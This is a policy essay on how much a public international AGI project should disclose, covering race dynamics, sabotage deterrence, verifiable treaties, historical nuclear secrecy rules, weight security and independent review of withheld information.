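Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of dangerous secrecy. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles but hid the real number, and the US Air Force privately estimated that they might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. This is possible, but learning the truth did not stop the United States from expanding its force to more than 1,000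 missiles by 1965. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried to launch their own satellite four months later.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since nobody measured how decisive each race was. AI today seems closer to the dangerous end, because several laboratories are within months of one another and more compute improves models fairly predictably. A public AGI project that announced exactly how far it had got might therefore provoke its closest rival. But it could not hide much of its progress if it let outsiders use its models.

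### Disclosures that help a rival and disclosures that reassure it

Publication can reduce enmity as well as the lead. A state that expects to receive the results loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. In the two-team formula, publication makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger factor than it reduces the lead. The table gives illustrative numbers.

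| What the leader does | Lead | Enmity | Safety it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Publishes its methods | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Makes a credible promise to share the benefits | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Publishes its methods and makes the promise | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without a formal model in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the frontier. The leader then loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to add and can be added only after the rest of the AI is finished. A careful developer with several close rivals would lose its lead during those months. Secrecy about methods seems to preserve a lead of between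 a few months and a year, so publishing them could remove the time needed for such a pause. A close race also rules out safety measures that make an AI slower or weaker.

Bostrom favors openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. This openness allows outside scrutiny and can calm rivals, who have less to fear from a project's success if they can see that the project serves widely shared goals. Openness about capabilities helps societies prepare, but it may make the race closer, and it shows governments when to take over a project.

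A project could try to get the benefits of both policies by publishing freely at first and closing later. Early results would have spread anyway by the time AGI was near, so the project would lose little advantage by publishing them. But as Bostrom points out, a policy that the project can reverse does not commit it to sharing AGI. Its early papers will not reassure rivals who expect it to close when AGI is near.

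Published safety techniques also reduce risk less than they otherwise would, because developers can use the extra safety to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this for competing laboratories. In the model, making safety effort 25 percent more productive would lower the risk of disaster from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories did not react. Because they race faster, the risk falls only to 66 percent. Most of the benefit remains, which is a good reason to publish.

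Evidence of danger does not slow rivals down in the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner gains a large advantage and a failure hurts everyone. The players deploy their AI as early as they would if there were no danger, however large the possible catastrophe. Real governments may be more easily frightened, but a project should not expect its safety findings to restrain rivals who still think that losing is intolerable.

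Another way to reassure a rival is to share technology only with states that accept limits. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, analyzes a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The follower in a technology race stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. If the leader paid in cash instead, it might stop paying once the follower was too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume it, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When the prize for winning is large, however, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

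This is an argument for sharing knowledge but not for publishing it. The leader must be able to withhold its next discovery from a follower that breaks the agreement, which it cannot do if it publishes everything.

### When a route to AGI becomes clear

Governments may tolerate openness only while AGI looks distant. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), argue that research may reach a point where the remaining problems are clear enough for large teams to work on them in parallel. A government could then save many years by spending heavily, as the United States did with the atomic bomb once physicists knew roughly how to build one. They predict that its incentives to be open and cooperate "may shift rather suddenly". Each state would realize that its rival could also sprint to AGI.

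Levin and Maas note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, or around $80 billion a year in 2020 terms. CERN's Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. In 2020 they doubted that the turning point had arrived, partly because no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. OpenAI now spends about $50 billion a year on compute alone, which suggests that it has arrived. They also assumed that only a few rich states could afford such a sprint, but private firms are now paying for it.

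Another of their warning signs is a government abruptly making its AI policy more nationalistic. The United States has tightened its chip controls with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

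Chip controls have opposing effects in the two-team model. They lengthen the American lead. If methods became public, compute would be one of the few advantages left, so a country that controls the chips risks less by publishing its methods. But the controls also give China more reason to fear an American victory, and greater enmity makes a lead of any given size less useful for safety.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, simplifies licensing for open-source exports, and does not restrict access through websites and apps. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

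The exemption protects openness for now, since researchers anywhere can keep using what Chinese laboratories have published. But officials who want to control a method must act before publication, so if they came to think a training method led to AGI, they would have to block the paper. A treaty could then require an international project with laboratories in China to publish results that the Chinese government had forbidden it to publish.

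These measures do not prove that governments have begun racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the common view that a state should race because its rival will race anyway, arguing that racing makes the rival more likely to do so. If this is right, presenting a public project as a way to beat China would weaken the case for it, however much it published.

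### The threat of sabotage

A project that is clearly winning might also come under attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence could use it against rivals if it keeps control, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat of a cyberattack might be enough to deter the state.

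*superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the proposal for its possible measures, which range from espionage and blackmail to attacks on power plants and physical strikes. The post calls this a "Hot War" and objects that Hendrycks and colleagues still dismiss a negotiated moratorium as unrealistic. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

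Governments would probably consider sabotage, but that does not mean it would keep the peace. In nuclear deterrence, each side can recognize an attack and knows roughly what the response would be. A training run about to produce a dangerous AI, however, may look much like the one before it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. A rival might attack too early, or wait until the developer had copied the weights to several sites and a strike could no longer destroy them.

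Rival states are less likely to attack a project because of a false rumor if it announces its mandate and lets observers watch its training runs. But they would still fear an AGI that only its owners could use, even if they knew everything about the project's budget. Publishing the weights would remove much of the motive to attack, since a rival would gain little by bombing a data center to stop a model it already has. A rival with less compute might still attack to keep the project from running millions of copies, and everyone would face the misuse that published weights make possible.

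Rivals can also misread caution. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. For example, if a project keeps its weights secret to protect the public from terrorists, a foreign general may think it is preparing a weapon. To reassure such a rival, the project would have to provide evidence that it is not.

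### One project and a ban on all others

The most direct way to end a race to build advanced AI is to allow only one developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution with the exclusive right to develop it. Member countries would ban training runs elsewhere above a set limit, which the paper suggests should be 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud companies, which already track their customers' usage, would enforce the limit. Members would also register AI chips and deny them to countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

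Scientists at the facility would first try to build models that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones, and would make more capable models only if they succeeded. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop. A team with no competitors can stop without being overtaken. The member states would share the benefits, beginning with narrow scientific results such as medical discoveries.

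But MAGIC would be far less open than CERN. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, scientists would know only their own part of the work, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. The project would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues have a good reason for proposing this secrecy, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable might also make a large, dangerous one more capable. The public would know that the project existed and what it was for, but little about how it worked.

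The ban would also need constant revision. According to outside estimates, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times the suggested limit when the proposal appeared. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall to about an eightieth of its original level within four years to keep out equally capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall, but each reduction would affect more companies and universities.

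Their example of successful secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which hid its purpose from the public although 130,000 people worked on it. But Soviet spies still learned about its work, which probably saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In MAGIC, many of the people with access would come from countries that distrust one another, and a single stolen copy of the model could restart the race.

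Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. The United States and China would both have to close or hand over their leading laboratories, and each would have to trust that the other had done so. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the proposal, has since called on governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

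### Limits that rivals can check

Governments could instead keep their own projects and agree on limits that each can verify. The two-team model shows why this might help. Suppose both sides must keep their safety at 0.8 or more. The follower can no longer win by cutting its safety to almost nothing, so a leader with a lead of 0.05 can keep its safety at 0.85 instead of 0.1. With a lead of 0.2, it could keep complete safety. If its lead fell from 0.2 to 0.05, its safety would therefore drop by 0.15, compared with 0.3 without the agreement. A verified minimum would make openness about methods less dangerous during the race.

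The calculation assumes that inspectors can measure safety, but nobody can do this reliably. An agreement would instead have to require certain tests, or a share of compute for safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case in which every laboratory must spend 25 percent of its effort on safety. The laboratories respond by racing faster, but the risk of disaster still falls from about 75 to 54 percent.

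Past agreements show how much depends on verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five of them. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed short-notice inspections and permanent monitors at some missile plants, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it with a weapons program that stayed secret until defectors exposed it. Even inspections did not reveal Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group made public in 2002.

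Verification can also end when relations worsen. Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Russia and the United States both said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could confirm that the other was doing so.

Compute is probably the easiest part of AI to verify. Large data centers are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count chips without seeing a model's weights. But a chip count shows only how large a training run could be, not what the model learned or whether better methods made it more capable than expected. Stronger checks would examine the training itself, and governments might refuse them to protect their secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention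 because it could have exposed companies' confidential information.

The United States and China have so far made promises without inspections. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel is still a sensible start, because each side can warn the other about an accident without explaining how to build the model that caused it.

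Inspectors can keep their findings confidential. The commission that handled disputes under START I met in confidence and shared its conclusions only with the two governments. An AGI project could likewise let a rival's inspectors count its chips and watch its tests while telling the public almost nothing. Such inspections might be enough to prevent an attack or slow a race, but citizens would learn about the project's risks only if the treaty also required the project to publish them.

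## What a public project can disclose while withholding weights and methods

A treaty can require a project both to publish its test results and to guard its model weights. Brundage explains why these duties are compatible. Model weights are a list of numbers, so keeping them secure means keeping them secret. The organization that owns them doesn't need the same secrecy, because publishing records such as council minutes doesn't give anyone access to the weights.

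### Security before capability

Brundage's plan for a civilian coalition has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Design and build secure chips and data centers.
2. Pool safety research, and agree on a plan for moving to more capable models.
3. Pool compute, engineers and training methods to build AI well beyond the human level.
4. Distribute the benefits, through remote access, weaker models and perhaps eventually open weights.

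Security comes first because a coalition that pooled its methods before it could protect them would create a valuable target for thieves. This first step would succeed when outsiders had good reason to believe that removing the weights would require a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Experts would regularly try to break in, and once engineers had fixed the weaknesses, the coalition could publish how often the attempts had succeeded. Brundage suggests the US National Security Agency for this work, but admits that its involvement could make the project look like part of the national security state, or actually make it part of that state.

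In the second step, rival companies would test one another's models, and the public would debate how much risk to accept. Brundage's example is accepting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. This debate needs no secret information about methods, so the coalition could hold it entirely in the open.

Brundage doesn't propose freezing AI development during the first two steps of the plan, so a firm could build AGI before the secure data centers were ready.

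Secrecy about methods also makes the project harder for outsiders to trust. Brundage would try a rule that each team know only its own part of the methods, so that a defector could not take everything. But those employees could not vouch for the whole. If the rule made it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, Brundage would drop it and rely on the coalition's lead in compute.

### The Smyth Report

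In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth argued that citizens are ultimately responsible for their nation's policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed. He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb to everyone else.

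Officials also released some information because they thought it would make the remaining secrets easier to keep, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Energy Department account. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the Smyth Report's foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, describes the result as a gift to democracy that came with a threat of prison.

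Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, wrote the rules for what the report could contain. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. Each piece of information had to pass three tests:

1. It was important for understanding the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
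3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The Manhattan Project's disclosure rules excluded details of how to build a bomb. The public learned what the project was for, how it was organized and much of the physics behind it, but only after the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan. Americans could debate what to do next, but it was too late to object to the project itself. An AGI project that wanted the public's consent would have to publish this kind of information before it trained the model.

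The third test is useful for judging training methods because it measures how much effort publication would save a rival. An AGI project could ask whether 15 researchers with a thousand chips would find a method within a year. As AI takes over more research, the same team could discover more, so the project would have to release more. But some methods may be both easy to find and dangerous to advertise, so the project would also need a list of things it would never release, which should include the newest model's weights and the complete recipe for training it.

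Groves soon asked Tolman for a policy on releasing more. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer, thought there were probably good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. It gave the main responsibility for recommending releases to scientists who knew each field.

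This system was slow at first. Reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and many outside scientists dismissed the result as insignificant, according to OSTI. In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000.

Quist also writes that the Army at first refused to publish anything its guide did not specifically list as unclassified. After scientists objected, the Army agreed to let the reviewers use their judgment. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy the default for information about nuclear weapons and power. Officials could release something only if they determined that publication would not harm national security, which they found hard to establish.

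### Open unless classified

The American government chose the opposite default for university science. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a presidential directive usually called NSDD-189, keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that thinks national security requires control must classify the work, and it must consider classification before awarding the grant. It cannot restrict unclassified research or its publication unless a statute allows it.

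The government adopted this policy although Soviet bloc spies were targeting American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that open publication of fundamental research contributed little to the loss of technology. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), the national security adviser confirmed that the policy would remain in effect during a review of export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) still describes American policy as generally open, with exceptions for classified work and some export-controlled information.

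Recent controls mostly concern people and institutions. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes automated vetting of research proposals, monitoring of some funded projects, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities such as listed Chinese military companies. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announces further protection for research the department funds. An international AGI project could therefore publish every paper while its host country excluded some members' scientists.

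NSDD-189 probably wouldn't cover an AGI's training methods. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. But its practice of deciding early what to restrict is worth copying, because it makes it harder for officials to call a result sensitive after it has embarrassed them. Although no one can foresee everything a new model will do, the project could decide before training that votes, accidents and failure rates will be public, and that the newest training methods will not.

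### What the project would publish

The table applies this approach to the five levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the public gets | When | Who sees more | Who could be harmed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and mandate | Treaty, members, sites, and the goals set for the AGI | Before training starts | Rivals' inspectors | Members, if a rival races or attacks | Consent |
| Rules, budget and decisions | Votes, reasons, contracts and spending | Within weeks | Auditors and cleared legislators | Members, if details expose a weakness | Consent and limits on power |
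| Safety findings | Failure rates, accidents and testers' disagreements | Before each release, with attack details after repair | Independent testers | The public, if a report teaches an attack | Scrutiny |
| Training methods | Safety techniques, and other methods that several laboratories have found | At once for most safety techniques, later for the rest | Reviewers and selected safety researchers | The public, as AGI gets cheaper | Scrutiny and shared benefits |
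| Model weights | Harmless narrow models and older general ones | Once comparable models are public | Researchers inside secure sites | Anyone, if attackers run the model | Shared benefits and limits on power |

The mandate should state what the AGI is supposed to do and whom it obeys. Forethought's draft treaty treats the constraints on the AI's goals as a major decision, and suggests one that would keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The project could publish this rule without revealing how engineers trained the model to follow it. Brundage also wants it to be clear which employees can change a model's behavior and which can only know about it.

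If a public AGI project has to choose between explaining its decisions and itemizing its spending, it should explain its decisions. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) observes that a public institution may account for every euro in a small project without explaining why it started the larger program. Voters would learn more from the council's reasons for approving a huge training run than from an itemized electricity bill. The bill would also reveal more to a rival about the project's computers.

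Deciding when to disclose safety findings is harder. Petropoulos and colleagues favor disclosing the capabilities and goals of models that are still in training. Otherwise, the public might learn about an AGI only after the project had used it internally for months. But a close rival could use precise scores to decide when to cut corners. The project could instead announce that a model had crossed a danger threshold, explain how it would respond, and give the scores to independent testers. It could also publish its auditors' reports, which the companies that signed the White House accord may keep private.

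### Access without the file

The project could let many people use an AGI while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic's November 2026 release is a commercial example of such structured access. According to the company's announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

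This arrangement lets anyone use the model for ordinary work, while a security team can apply for help with tasks that Fable would otherwise refuse. Publishing the weights would give everyone both kinds of access. If the team misuses the model, Anthropic can end the team's access. But Anthropic decides who qualifies. A public project would need published criteria and an independent appeals process, or its staff could favor applicants from powerful member states.

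Different research needs different access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders can develop tests and look for failures by querying a model through an interface. Researchers who study how the model computes its answers need its weights and design, though they may not need the latest model. Brundage suggests special interfaces or on-site research. For example, a scientist could submit an experiment and receive measurements of the model's internal activity while the weights stayed on the project's servers.

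Outsiders must also be able to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. The project could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. Nobody could reconstruct the model from this number, but an inspector inside the data center could recompute it from the weights in use and check that it matches the published one.

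Testers also need the right to publish unwelcome conclusions. The project could remove instructions for an attack from their report, but it should not be able to remove the finding that an attack succeeded. Experts independent of both the project and the testers could read the deleted passages and state publicly whether they were dangerous.

### A project that studies only safety

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by not building AGI. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER, with its own engineers and large computers. Agreements with AI developers would give it access to their advanced models. Its researchers would study how to test models, make them more reliable and prevent misuse. They would publish their safety findings for use worldwide, while the members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

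An AI project most resembles CERN if its main product is knowledge that is most useful when everyone has it. A test for deception, for example, protects more people if every developer uses it.

But Ho and colleagues warn that even this project could spread dangerous technology. Researchers with access to a model might copy its weights, imitate it by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to build another. Firms might refuse access for the same reasons. They propose restricted membership, separate compartments for sensitive information, structured access and internal review. Each makes the project less like CERN, although a chemist or a psychologist could still contribute tests without seeing the most sensitive information.

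The project might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they can influence frontier models. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let the same person work in both places but would also mean that more people knew a firm's secrets. Governments that mainly want better safety research should still prefer this project to building another AGI, because it could publish most of its results. It would do little about the concentration of power, since the firms would keep control of the models.

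### What it takes to protect the weights

RAND, an American research institute, distinguishes five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third organized criminals and dishonest insiders. The fourth should withstand the routine operations of leading state hackers, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. An AGI would be a high-priority target, so Brundage wants the fifth level.

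Keeping the weights secure would require new technology. When Brundage wrote, the largest AI data centers were insecure, and the secure government ones were apparently much smaller. Chips had protected areas that made theft harder, but these were too small for a full-sized model. Brundage thinks governments would have to push chipmakers to solve this, because demand for chips was so high that individual AI companies had little bargaining power.

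Withholding weights and methods is harder in a community like CERN's. CERN (2024) reports 26,462 registered people and 180,000 visitors a year. Its security policy aims to reduce risks while preserving what it calls the "campus spirit". This policy works for a laboratory with few scientific secrets to lose.

Suppose each person with access to an AGI's weights had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 1 percent. If everyone registered at CERN had access, it would be about 93 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but the risk grows with the number of people who have access, so an AGI project could not give the weights to every visiting scientist, even if nearly all of them were honest.

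Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore divide the work into two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could join most lower-tier programs, while in-house teams would do the most sensitive research in secure facilities. Full member states could access upper-tier models, but partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. The lower tier could keep the campus spirit. But partial members would help pay for an institution whose most dangerous work they could not examine, so they would depend on the published safety findings.

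Secrecy from outsiders doesn't stop a member government from seizing the model. In the proposal that accompanies its draft treaty, Forethought therefore suggests encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each of the nine founding members a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six countries, would have to agree to unlock them.

Cryptographers can divide a key this way. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member knows one point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and read off the key, but one member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

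Splitting the key protects a stored model better than a running one. The chips need usable weights to run the model, so the people who operate them might be able to copy the weights or change what the model does. Forethought's proposal would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centers. That would make a seizure less useful, but if one switch were enough, a single government might be able to halt the project for selfish reasons. Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make information security harder.

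### How an open project could become secret

The most serious objection to partial openness is that whoever decides what is dangerous can also hide failure or abuse, as happened in the American atomic program. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium without properly informing them. In April 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission memo directed that documents on human experiments be kept secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The commission's reviewers were releasing hundreds of scientific papers that same year, so steady publication did not show that its secrecy was honest.

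An AGI project could end up concealing its safety tests through a series of defensible decisions. It might first delete the instructions for an attack from a safety report. Later it might withhold the test's failure rate, because a high rate would encourage attackers, and then the fact that it had run the test. Outsiders could not distinguish a justified deletion from a cover-up. The danger would be greatest when the AGI became powerful enough to help its controllers dominate others, because the security argument for silence would also be strongest then.

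Petropoulos and colleagues propose preparing for such pressure with a plan that specifies in advance which capabilities would trigger wider security clearances, more vetting or more centralized control. This is better than inventing emergency rules in a crisis, since the public can read the plan beforehand. But the triggers would also need to bring in stronger outside checks, or the plan would only determine when the project becomes less open. Under the same proposal, the board of member governments has no formal external oversight and would appoint the first members of the expert bodies that audit the project.

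#### Independent review

Reviewers would be more independent if national courts or scientific academies chose them, and more effective if they could order a release themselves. They could check a random sample of the withheld documents instead of reading them all. Suppose the project withheld 400 documents, including 20 that contained nothing dangerous and were withheld to hide failures. A random sample of 40 would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. If only one document had been withheld to hide a scandal, the chance of finding it would be 10 percent. Random checks can therefore reveal repeated concealment, but they will usually miss an isolated case.

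#### Expiry dates

If secrecy expires automatically, officials have to justify keeping a document secret, instead of researchers having to justify its release. The usual American limit of 25 years would be too long to be useful for AI. The project could set a one-year limit for training methods, because rivals would probably find most of them by then. Each renewal would need a written reason and a larger majority of the reviewers. The project could publish the number of renewals even when it could not name the methods. Weights should stay secret until a condition is met, such as working defenses, rather than until a set date.

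#### Cleared legislators

Legislators with security clearances can examine the secret part of a budget and ask whether it matches the mandate, but they may be unable to tell anyone what they find. In 2011 two members of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that Americans would be shocked to learn how their government interpreted a surveillance law, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining. The public learned that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. An AGI treaty should therefore let a group of cleared legislators from several countries force a public vote on releasing a finding, which would at least reveal that a dispute existed.

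#### Protected whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely people to notice a secret that samples and legislators miss. Brundage wants staff to be able to quickly disprove any false claim by the leadership about who has access to the models and what those people can do with them. This requires enough people to know the truth, so the project should not strictly compartmentalize its rules and safety findings, even if it does so with its methods.

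National whistleblower laws might not protect these employees. According to CERN's 2024 presentation, CERN has extraterritorial status as an international organization, and an AGI project would probably have similar status. The treaty itself would have to forbid retaliation and provide an independent tribunal to hear complaints. It would also have to let employees take secret evidence to the reviewers, and to the cleared legislators if the reviewers failed to act. Employees could then report a hidden accident through these channels without being punished, though they would still face punishment for publishing the weights.
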